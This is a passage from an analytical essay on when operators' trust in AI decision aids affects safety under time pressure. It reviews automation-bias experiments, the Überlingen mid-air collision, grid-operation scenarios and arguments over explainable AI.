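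*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had learned to diagnose the faults without the aid and had been told always to check its diagnoses. Half of them saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. At the end, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

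Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure trusted it less and looked at 97.4% of the information they needed for a full check, compared with 92.0% for the others. This fits the objection, although the early failure might have made students more careful for some reason other than lower trust. Whether the aid gave five or twenty correct diagnoses before the last diagnosis made no significant difference.

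Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to recognize the error. Four of these five seem to have looked at the data without taking it in. So a record that an operator completed every step of a check doesn't prove that the check protected anyone.

Lijo's model shows how much trust could matter when there is plenty of time. As in Dell'Acqua's theory, people check only while it is worth the effort, so the less often they expect errors, the sooner they stop. Suppose that κ is two minutes and that missing an error costs as much as 2,000 minutes of the operator's work more than catching it. If the operator believes that a share q of recommendations is wrong, the best checking time is

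2 × ln(q / 0.001) minutes

and zero if q is 0.1% or less. The table gives the results for a system that is in fact wrong 5% of the time, with 13 minutes available for checking.

| Error rate the operator expects | Time spent checking | Wrong recommendations accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4 minutes | 0.1 |
| 5% | 7.8 minutes | 1 |
| 0.5% | 3.2 minutes | 10 |
| 0.1% | None | 50 |

All four operators have the same system and the same amount of time, but the most trusting one accepts 500 times as many wrong recommendations as the least trusting one. A blackout would be far worse than losing 2,000 minutes of work, which would justify longer checks. But as long as both operators check, one who expects a tenth of the true error rate will always let through ten times as many errors as one who expects the true rate. Lijo calculates that the combined loss from checking time and missed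 errors is nearly five times as large for an operator who expects a tenth of the true rate as for one who expects ten times the true rate.

Lijo tested the prediction only on AI reviewers. A model that checked short briefs for wrong figures received either the true error rate or a tenth of that rate. When it received the lower rate, it checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it received the true rate. Whether people would respond as strongly is unknown.

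One reply to the objection is that checking can become a habit that doesn't depend on trust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent users of chatbots and found almost no correlation between how much they trusted a chatbot's answers and how often they said they checked them (0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). About two thirds said they double-checked information before acting on it.

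This is weak evidence about control rooms. Each quantity came from a single survey question, and people may check less than they say they do. When Pyae left out five participants who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, which is consistent with a slight tendency for trusting users to check less. Pyae also observes that people using decision aids often can't check the advice independently when they have to decide, whereas chatbot users usually can.

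A stronger reply is that a company can make the check compulsory. Some of the students on the simulated spacecraft didn't cross-check even though they had instructions to, so an instruction may not be enough. But the control software could block a switch until a simulation shows that no line would exceed its limit, unless there is too little time to run one. The operator's trust would then have much less influence on whether a bad switch goes ahead.

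Only part of the argument holds. An operator with enough time doesn't need to trust the system, although trusting it too much can still do harm. In the five-minute case, an operator who trusts a good system too little can also lose the line.

### Systems that operators switch off

Distrust can also matter long before an emergency, because operators may switch off a system they don't trust. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* warns that they will do this in buildings, which warm up and cool down so slowly that a facility manager usually has plenty of time to examine what the AI is doing.

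If operators switch off a grid assistant in May because they distrust it, it can't help them in a January emergency when they have only five minutes to act. Their distrust reduces safety during the emergency, even though they acted on it months earlier.

However, someone deciding whether to switch a system off has time to investigate. They could run it on last winter's overloads, compare its advice with what the operators did, and decide on that evidence rather than on a general feeling about the system. Operators also don't need much trust to leave a system on if they can check its advice. TenneT's operators used GridOptions competently with only moderate trust.

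If operators always had time to check and to find another remedy, losing the assistant would mostly mean more work and expense. Switching it off endangers the grid mainly because some emergencies leave no time for either. The argument therefore holds for where the harm from distrust occurs, but not for when distrust has its effect. It must also assume that the system is switched on.

### Advice that nobody can check

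Suppose the assistant recommends starting a gas plant tonight because it predicts that the wind will drop tomorrow. The operator has hours to decide but can't find out whether the prediction is right until tomorrow. In the formula, c is therefore longer than any time available before the decision, so T is always less than c + x.

It would be more accurate to say that trust matters for safety when the operator can't check the advice before acting, whether because time is short or for another reason. The original argument still holds if "short" means shorter than a check would take, but it would be odd to call six hours short, and something other than time is what really prevents the check.

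Extra time is still useful when a check is impossible. The operator can get a second forecast from another provider, or start the plant at low output and raise it if the wind drops. These steps reduce the harm if the recommendation is wrong, so less depends on whether the operator was right to trust it.

Even when a check is possible, the operator has to trust the things it depends on. An operator who simulates the switch relies on the simulator and its input measurements. In one of the projects behind *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, control methods looked promising in simulation, but when engineers used them in a university building, the gap between simulation and reality was larger than expected. A simulation may also confirm a bad switch if the assistant and the simulator use the same faulty measurement.

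Checking is still useful. Operators may have used a simulator for years and compared its predictions with what happened on the grid, so they may have much better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a new assistant. But having enough time removes the need to trust the assistant only if the operator has a trustworthy check that is independent of the assistant.

### Many recommendations at once

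A storm may overload several lines at the same time. Suppose that one operator receives n recommendations, all with the same deadline, and deals with them one after another. Carrying out all of them takes n × x, so the number that the operator can check first is at most

(T − n × x) / c

rounded down. The table uses the earlier times of six minutes for checking and two for acting, and gives the operator 30 minutes.

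| Recommendations | Checked | Carried out or refused unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 |

Thirty minutes is ample time to check one recommendation but far too little to check ten. Time can also run short without an emergency. An operator who needs eight minutes per recommendation can check 7.5 per hour, so if the assistant produces ten per hour, some will go unchecked, even if they all concern tomorrow's plan.

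Answering this objection requires measuring available time as the operator's working time per recommendation rather than the time left before a decision is due. The argument then holds, and it also covers quiet days when the assistant produces more advice than anyone can examine.

A control room can also reduce the time that checking takes. Several operators can share the work, and a single simulation can test several switching actions at once. Operators should test them together anyway, because two actions that are safe separately may overload a line when combined. When operators still can't check everything, they can start with the recommendations that would do the most harm if they were wrong. Trust then matters most for the recommendations left unchecked, where mistakes would do the least harm.

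### Decisions that managers and regulators make at leisure

Managers and regulators decide whether a control room gets an assistant and whether it may act without approval. They can take a year to decide, and their decision affects every recommendation the assistant then makes. If they trust a poor system, the grid may become less safe even though they had plenty of time to decide.

The argument also applies to people with a year to decide, though, because they can test the system instead of taking it on trust, just as an operator with 15 minutes can run the simulation. Either may still skip the check if they already trust the system.

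But their checks take much longer because they have to assess the whole system rather than one switch. If checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.1%, as in the example above, the earlier formula for clean records requires about 3,000 checked cases without an error. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours of work, which a grid company could manage within a year.

That would be enough for ordinary days, but real storms are too rare to supply so many cases. Even a regulator with a year to decide therefore has to trust the simulator for storms.

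People decide in advance how much to automate for situations in which operators have no time to act. If a power line will disconnect in 30 seconds, the operator's trust can't change the outcome. But engineers chose the settings of the automatic protection long before, and they could test those settings only against the faults they had thought of.

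## Evidence on decisions made with little time

Several experiments have reduced the time people have to use an automated aid and recorded how they respond to its advice. Aviation and power grids also provide real cases in which people or machines have seconds or less to act.

### More reliance, for better or worse

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This greater dependence improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

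The reliance model predicts this pattern. Time pressure probably also lowers h, a person's chance of success without the aid, because people find fewer targets when they have less time to search. Some of the extra reliance may therefore have been a sensible response to the deadline.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes another 2009 experiment, by Rice and Keller, in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy to find.

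Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could correct underreliance on very reliable aids. A grid company that tried this would need to know that its assistant stays reliable in the emergencies that leave operators short of time, and it couldn't learn that from a record containing few storms.

### Sixty seconds for a puzzle

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It briefly explained each choice by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it. People could check any recommendation against the rules.

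In the main experiment, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some saw no timer, while others saw one that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each puzzle, although they could take longer. The best answer to a puzzle scored 1 and the second-best scored 0.5. On this scale, the AI alone would have scored 0.70.

| Help from the AI | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
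|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| None | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

The AI helped people more when they were timed. The timer lowered scores by 15 points for people who worked alone and by 3 points for people who had the AI's advice. But when the advice appeared at the same time as the puzzle, the timer also made people follow much more of the bad advice (p = 0.008).

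Time pressure lowered scores only slightly, but it led people to follow many more bad recommendations. Without a timer, people took 76 seconds per puzzle, so they could do about 16 in 20 minutes, with wrong or second-best advice from the AI on about six. With a timer, they took 41 seconds, so they could do about 29, with such advice on about 12. By this estimate, people followed two or three bad recommendations per session without a timer and about seven with one. The timed group also got more puzzles right, which might justify the extra errors for a doctor with a long queue, but not for a grid operator if a single switching error could start a cascading failure.

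People who followed a lot of bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten, though personality questionnaires hardly predicted who would. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice straight away and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others were about equally accurate either way. A company could probably identify operators who tend to follow bad advice better with a simulator than with a questionnaire.

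### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who work in pathology, including doctors and residents. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside each one. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

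| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Right judgements that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |

With the AI's help and a ten-second limit, the experts were on average slightly more accurate than when they worked alone with no time limit. The last row gives the number of cases in which an expert had correctly placed a sample above or below 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a certain DNA test, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. The time limit made no difference to how often this happened.

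Rosbach and colleagues report that the time limit made these errors more severe, with the average rising from 19.4 to 27.8 points. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in five.

The rise in reliance is statistically stronger (p < 0.01), though the measure has a flaw. If I is an expert's first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, then

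reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5 on the reliance measure. But an expert who also starts at 40%, ignores the AI and happens to say 35% the second time scores 5/(25 + 5), or 0.17, despite moving away from the advice. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the measure even if experts relied on the AI no more than before.

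*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, avoids this problem by accounting for the direction of the change. It found that the AI's estimate still carried more weight with the time limit than without it, though always slightly less than the experts' own first estimates. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

### Whether the advice comes first

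In some experiments, people relied on AI less when they had less time. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time for studying a problem from the time for making a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the initial study time depended on the task.

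People in a hurry may stay with whatever answer they already have, which would explain both sets of results. That answer is the AI's if the advice is on the screen from the start, or their own if they have already given one. Swaroop and colleagues describe the psychology behind this, in which people start from an initial value and adjust away from it, but stop adjusting sooner when time is short.

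The order of advice and inspection also mattered in experiments where people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter time made their results worse if they saw the automated advice before inspecting the X-ray themselves, but not if they saw it afterwards.

Time pressure may make people rely more on AI in some situations but not in others. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, and uses this claim to test a new measure of reliance, which should give higher scores to people who have one hour for a programming task than to people who have four. The claim may well hold for programmers who can use an AI tool from the start, but an operator who has already chosen a remedy when the assistant's recommendation arrives may have too little time to reconsider that choice.

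### Explanations under a time limit

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied the time limit and the explanation. Their 302 participants did the hotel-review task from Schemmer and colleagues, again answering before and after they saw the AI's verdict. A third saw no explanation, a third saw words highlighted by LIME, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

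Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. One scheme paid 50 cents for every right answer, another also deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer, and the third paid 50 cents only for right answers given within 30 seconds. The AI was wrong on half the reviews.

With written explanations, the time limit made people less likely to follow correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. Both drops were significant (p < 0.01, uncorrected for multiple tests). Both measures also fell with highlighted words. Accuracy fell only slightly overall.

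Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, and one participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." But if people had simply followed more advice, they would also have followed more of the right advice, and those who saw explanations followed less of it. They became worse at telling good advice from bad, which is a more serious problem because relying more on the AI at least helps when the system is good.

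Without a time limit, the written explanations improved both measures compared with no explanation, but the time limit cancelled that benefit. The improvement is surprising because ChatGPT wrote the explanations without knowing how the classifier worked, and could have argued for either verdict. They can't have helped by showing how the AI reached its answer, so perhaps they made people think harder about the review.

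Nobody recorded whether people read the explanations, but many can't have read them carefully. The reviews were 45 to 120 words long. At 240 words a minute, just reading the review takes 11 to 30 seconds, and people under the time limit spent an average of 20 seconds on the whole task.

The threat of losing money, by contrast, made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but hardly changed their accuracy. They had little to check the advice against, since people who judge these reviews unaided are right only about 55% of the time. More time and effort help an operator only if the operator has some way to check the advice.

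Unexpectedly, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. Trust had no reliable link with accuracy.

Explanations did better in the experiment with uncrewed vehicles mentioned earlier, where transparency made decisions more accurate. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, also found that people rated the more transparent display as more trustworthy and easier to use. Having 12 seconds instead of 25 lowered accuracy and raised workload. Transparency was still useful under the shorter limit, but it didn't reduce either effect.

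### Hurrying with time to spare

People under time pressure often used less time than they had. Swaroop and colleagues gave participants 60 seconds per puzzle, but when the advice came with the puzzle, participants took an average of 41 seconds. Haduong and Smith gave participants 30 seconds per review, about as long as people took with no limit, but participants with the limit took only 20 seconds.

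This doesn't fit the three time bands, which are based on the assumption that an operator who has time to check a recommendation is free to do so. A countdown on the screen may make operators skip a check that they could have finished. A grid assistant that displayed the minutes left before a line disconnects would be informative, but it might also have this effect. It might be safer to subtract the time needed to act and display only the time left for checking, but none of these experiments tested that.

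People can also keep working quickly after the time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timer on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timer kept a similar pace without it. This may be why overreliance did not differ significantly between blocks with and without a timer (p = 0.13). If operators behave the same way, working through a storm at night could affect how carefully they check recommendations the next morning.

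Extra time doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's advice, both wrong and right. Participants weren't assigned deliberation times, though, so those who took longer may have done so because they disagreed with the AI.

Better evidence comes from *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), in which Jiayin Zhi and colleagues had people write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. Pilot participants had needed about 20 minutes, so the researchers gave some people 10 minutes and others 30. Some could use a language model throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

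People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when both had 10 minutes, but tended to write worse ones when both had 30. According to Fu in *presenting at CHI*, a University of Chicago article, people who began with the model added hardly any arguments of their own when they had more time, while those who began alone added many.

Although writing an essay is very different from running a grid, a dispatcher who sees a recommended switch at the start of a quiet 15 minutes might likewise spend less of that time looking for other remedies than one who started without a recommendation.

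### Seconds to avoid a collision

Airliners carry equipment that detects other aircraft by radio and estimates whether they are about to come dangerously close. If so, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The equipment on the two aircraft coordinates these instructions, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The instruction comes without reasons, and the pilots have only seconds to respond, which is enough time to follow it but not to check it independently.

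On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigation agency, BFU. An air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About half a minute before the collision, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend, which the Boeing's crew followed.

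On the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the system was instructing them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending. As *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* recounts, the controller then repeated the instruction to descend and told them to hurry. The crew acknowledged this at once but didn't mention the alert. Eight seconds before the collision, the system instructed the Tupolev to climb faster.

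This case fits the middle time band, where people can act but can't check first. The crew's problem, however, was that two sources they had reason to trust gave them opposite instructions. With only a general willingness to trust the equipment, they would still not have known which source should take priority.

A clear rule could have settled in advance whether pilots should follow a collision alert or a controller who contradicts it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU found the international rules on responding to alerts ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The pilot James Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, explains that American rules told pilots to follow the alert if it conflicted with the controller, while the international rules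 didn't address such conflicts. He calls it unfair to blame the Tupolev's crew. BFU was most critical of the Swiss air traffic service, Skyguide, which accepted that it had not properly run its controller training and safety management.

BFU's report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, describes the system as a "last line of defence" and states that the only procedure after an alert is to follow it. This is partly because the system's instruction to one crew is safe only if the other crew doesn't move the same way. If each crew obeyed 95% of the time, independently of the other, both would obey in only about 90% of encounters. A crew that uses its own judgement therefore also makes the system less reliable for the people in the other aircraft.

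The danger of conflicting instructions was known before Überlingen. Albright describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft, carrying a total of 677 people, nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001. In a later incident, which Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, one crew initially followed its alert but then obeyed the controller instead. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. These cases show that conflicting instructions are a recurring problem, but they do not show how often pilots disobey alerts.

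### Actions that people are too slow to take

When a short circuit occurs on a power line, a protective relay, which monitors current and voltage, detects the fault and makes circuit breakers disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. The relay has finished before an operator sees an alarm. An explanation can help engineers find out later whether the relay acted correctly, but it can't change what the relay did.

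Congestion, meaning overloaded lines, usually develops more slowly. Operators often have minutes to respond, or hours if they anticipate the overload, as TenneT's operators can with GridOptions. The table compares these situations.

| Situation | Time to act | Who acts | What safety depends on at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | A fraction of a second | A relay | How engineers designed and set the relay |
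| Collision alert | Seconds | Pilots | Whether both crews follow the same rule |
| Overloaded line | Minutes | An operator | A check, or trust if the check takes too long |
| Congestion forecast for tomorrow | Hours | An operator | Whether the operator uses the time to check |

Short circuits fit the time bands best. Collision alerts fit them to the extent that nobody has time to check, but training and rules can matter more than each pilot's trust. In slower situations, the experiments suggest that operators who feel hurried may not check even when they could.

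Nuclear engineers use the criteria mentioned earlier to divide safety actions between people and machines before a plant starts running. Grid companies could likewise decide in advance what an AI assistant should do when people would have no time to check its recommendation. For example, it could act by itself or give no recommendation.

### Explanation designs for urgent decisions

Designers have proposed several ways to fit explanations into the time operators have. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* (Venditti, Minaskan Karabid and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for air traffic controllers at single-runway airports. The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and explains every change to that order in text. Each explanation has layers, so a controller can read the shortest version and ask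 for more detail if there is time.

For the overloaded line, the top layer might be "Southern line: 310 of 350 megawatts after the switch". The flows on every other line would be one click away, and the list of influential measurements would be below that. The order matters because the operator may see only the top layer in an emergency. Venditti and colleagues set out a design method and apply it to the runway assistant, but they don't report whether controllers made better or faster decisions with it.

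*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would choose explanations for operators based on their stress, workload and trust, which it would estimate from brain signals, heart signals and eye movements. The proposal starts from "swift trust", the provisional trust that members of a temporary team place in one another because they have no time to build trust gradually. An overloaded operator would get a short summary, and a stressed operator would get an early, calming explanation.

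Nobody has yet tested this concept, and parts of it could be dangerous. Fernando and colleagues suggest responding to poor AI performance with "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust", along with displays of confidence. A correction would be useful, but an operator who trusts the system less because it is making mistakes is responding correctly. Reassurance would restore that trust without good reason, when there is no time to check. Fernando and colleagues do warn against complacency, and a safer version of their system could adapt the length of an explanation without trying to influence the operator's trust.

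They also put more weight on explanations than the wider evidence supports. They cite a finding that explainability and users' understanding of causes account for over 58% of the variation in trust, but in the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined, explainability accounted for about 4%.

In their surgical case, Wabro and colleagues take nearly the opposite position and reject general demands for explainable clinical AI. They would endorse explanations only in settings where neither scientific evidence nor the judgement of the people affected counts against them. For a control room, the evidence would have to come from tests with realistic deadlines. The written explanations in Haduong and Smith's experiment would have passed a test without a time limit, but their benefit disappeared when people had 30 seconds.

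## How explanations can improve safety without raising trust

An explanation can make infrastructure safer without raising the operator's trust. Engineers can use explanations to find faults before a system reaches the control room, investigators to work out why something went wrong, and assessors to decide whether to approve a system. An explanation can also lead an operator to reject a bad recommendation.

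*Cyber resilience as an organizational outcome in the age of AI* (Vatn and Grøtan, 2025) describes the different explanations that groups around an AI system in critical infrastructure need. Data scientists want to know how much weight the model gives each input and how the model could fail. Engineers who build it into a larger system care more about whether it is reliable in its intended use. The company that runs the infrastructure needs assurance that the AI won't disrupt its procedures for preventing major accidents, and the regulator needs a more general explanation. Most of these readers have weeks to study an explanation, so they can use ones that would be useless to an operator in an emergency.

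### Finding faults before operation

A model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, tested whether explanations help people notice this. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without it.

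Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each photograph that mattered most to the classifier, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations, so some students might have worked out the role of snow anyway.

Most documented cases of this kind involve images or text, but a grid assistant could have the same fault. Suppose operators used to reconfigure a certain substation on hot days, when one line tended to overload. The assistant might learn to respond to a temperature sensor instead of the load on the line. If an explanation ranked the sensor as the most important input, an engineer could give the assistant the same grid states with different temperatures and see whether its recommendations changed.

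An unfaithful explanation does less harm here than in a control room, where an operator might act on it. The engineer can run that test, so the explanation might only waste an afternoon.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticize explainable AI but still call explanation tools useful for debugging. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they argue that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust by explaining opaque models, and that domain experts should verify the outputs instead.

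Engineers can sometimes diagnose a fault without looking inside the model. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. The moon's shape and colour make the cause easy to guess. Buijsman expects explanations to be more useful for subtler mistakes, but points out that knowing the cause doesn't always provide a remedy. Engineers can retrain a neural network on different data, or alter the parts that seem responsible, which may have side effects.

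### Reconstructing an incident

CISA and its partner agencies list a lack of explainability among the risks of AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. Their reason is that staff who can't tell how a model reached its output will find it harder to correct errors or audit the system, so recovery may take longer.

The investigation of the 2003 blackout shows how much of this work depends on good records. The U.S.-Canadian task force had to put more than 800 events in order, most of which happened within a few minutes. It compared time-stamped records from many companies, but some of the time stamps were wrong because a computer had fallen behind or nobody had set its clock to the national standard. The task force therefore recommended recorders with synchronised clocks.

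If an AI assistant had been involved, investigators would also have needed to know what it received and what it recommended. CISA advises companies to keep timestamped logs of an AI system's inputs and outputs, and to give the AI its own identity in the log so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine. With the exact inputs and a saved copy of the model, investigators could rerun the model and change one input at a time until the bad recommendation changed. This would be harder with a language model, because developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different answers.

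Investigators should also have any explanation the assistant displayed at the time. Even an explanation that misdescribed the assistant would be evidence of why the operator accepted the advice.

### Deciding whether to approve a system

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* summarises an older argument for transparency, which concerns assessors rather than users. Tests give some confidence in a system, but nobody can test every combination of inputs. If experts can read the system, they can also examine how it would behave in untested cases.

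The water demand model adds up one curve for each input, so an assessor can inspect its temperature curve at 42 degrees even if the data stop at 35. If the curve turns downwards there, the model will predict low demand in a severe heatwave, and the assessor can refuse approval until the developer corrects it.

Engineers can prove mathematically that some software meets its specification. MIRI cites examples from flight control and railways. But such a proof covers only the conditions that the specification's writers thought of. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) also describes this method as impractical for large neural networks.

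Assessors of neural networks therefore have to rely on a combination of evidence. Winther and Fredriksen describe a six-stage method by Hawkins and colleagues for building a structured argument that a machine-learning component is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Hawkins and colleagues have used it on a satellite system that detects wildfires. An explanation could support one claim in such an argument, for example that a grid assistant doesn't depend on a sensor that the company plans to remove.

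### Rejecting a bad recommendation

The clearest example of an explanation exposing poor advice in infrastructure comes from Project Bluebird, where the display let controllers see that Hawk was giving too much weight to a slightly faster aircraft. But they were commenting on a simulation and didn't have to accept or reject Hawk's instructions.

Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy fell. Those who had relied on it most while it was accurate did worst overall. In many other experiments, explanations made people accept more advice, so designers can't assume that an explanation will make people more critical.

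### The case that accuracy is enough

If explanations are useful mainly because they prevent errors, a sufficiently accurate system might not need them. London (2019) makes this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they knew it worked, even though they didn't know how. London argues that if doctors use a less accurate AI because they can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

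London limits this argument to fields where people understand the underlying causes poorly. But power grid engineers know the physics of power flow and can calculate what a switch will do, so the argument gives a grid company no reason to skip that calculation.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, considers three reasons for wanting to understand a model and finds each of them weak:

- People may want a justification for believing the output, but a reliable process already provides one. Computational reliabilists hold the same view.
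- People may want to detect discrimination, but they can do this by comparing outcomes for different groups.
- People may need to reconcile the output with their own judgement when the two conflict, but for this they need only know which inputs the system considered.

Buijsman interprets these arguments as appeals to outcomes. On this view, a procedure is justified if it gives the right result often enough. A fair system of criminal trials meets this standard even though courts sometimes convict innocent people.

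### Why a system's accuracy doesn't carry over to decisions

Buijsman accepts that standard for the sake of argument but applies it to the final decision. In high-risk settings a person usually makes that decision, so the AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine how often the decision is right. In the reliance model, for example, the cautious operator uses a system that is right 95% of the time but succeeds in only 89.4% of cases.

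Buijsman also cites a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 improved their work on product ideas by 40%. On a business problem where GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't, and a short training session on using it widened this gap. GPT-4 is now an old model, but people could make the same mistake with a better one when it lacks information they have.

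A grid company usually can't establish that its system would still be right 95% of the time in storms, and a wrong switch probably does more harm than a missed opportunity. Both points weaken the argument, which a defender of London could make, that the company could let the system act alone because adding a human lowers accuracy from 95% to 89.4%.

Buijsman's case has a weakness, because evidence that people rely on AI poorly doesn't show that explanations correct the problem. Buijsman concedes that counterfactuals and lists of influential inputs have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments, which also counts against Krishnan's claim that knowing the inputs is enough. But people in those experiments were also no better at predicting what the AI would do, so Buijsman infers that the explanations hadn't made them understand it. Explanations that do produce understanding might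 still improve decisions.

That is possible, but every failed explanation could be dismissed this way. Researchers could test the idea by measuring how well people predict the system's outputs, then checking whether a type of explanation that improves their predictions also improves their decisions.

Buijsman's other argument about outcomes concerns mistakes discovered later. People contesting a decision may accept all the data but object to the reasoning. A neighbouring grid company, for instance, might accept every measurement behind a switching decision but complain that the assistant gave too little weight to the flow on its own lines. Unless somebody can explain how the assistant weighed the measurements, the two companies have little to discuss and engineers don't know what to change.

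Some philosophers think that people are owed explanations even when these don't improve outcomes. Vredenburgh, whom Buijsman discusses, argues that explanations help people speak up for their own interests and hold decision-makers to account. In grid operation, this argument is strongest when a power shortage forces someone to choose which districts to cut off.

### Explaining the decision instead of the AI

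Buijsman concludes that people must be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily the AI that helped them make it. Companies should therefore avoid uses in which the AI's output is nearly the same as the decision and a human only checks it. The table shows three uses that Buijsman endorses and what each might look like on a grid.

| Use | What the AI does | How people decide | Possible use on a grid |
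|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis diagnosis | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | Clinicians interpret the test results | Suggests which combinations of failures to simulate |
| Breast cancer screening | Reads each image independently of a radiologist | Either can refer a patient for further examination | Looks for future overloads alongside existing software |
| Insurance claims | Approves clear cases | Employees judge all the others without its help | Approves simple maintenance requests and leaves the rest to planners |

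In each case, a person can justify the important decision without mentioning the AI. A planner who rejects a maintenance request has examined it personally, and a clinician who diagnoses sepsis can point to test results.

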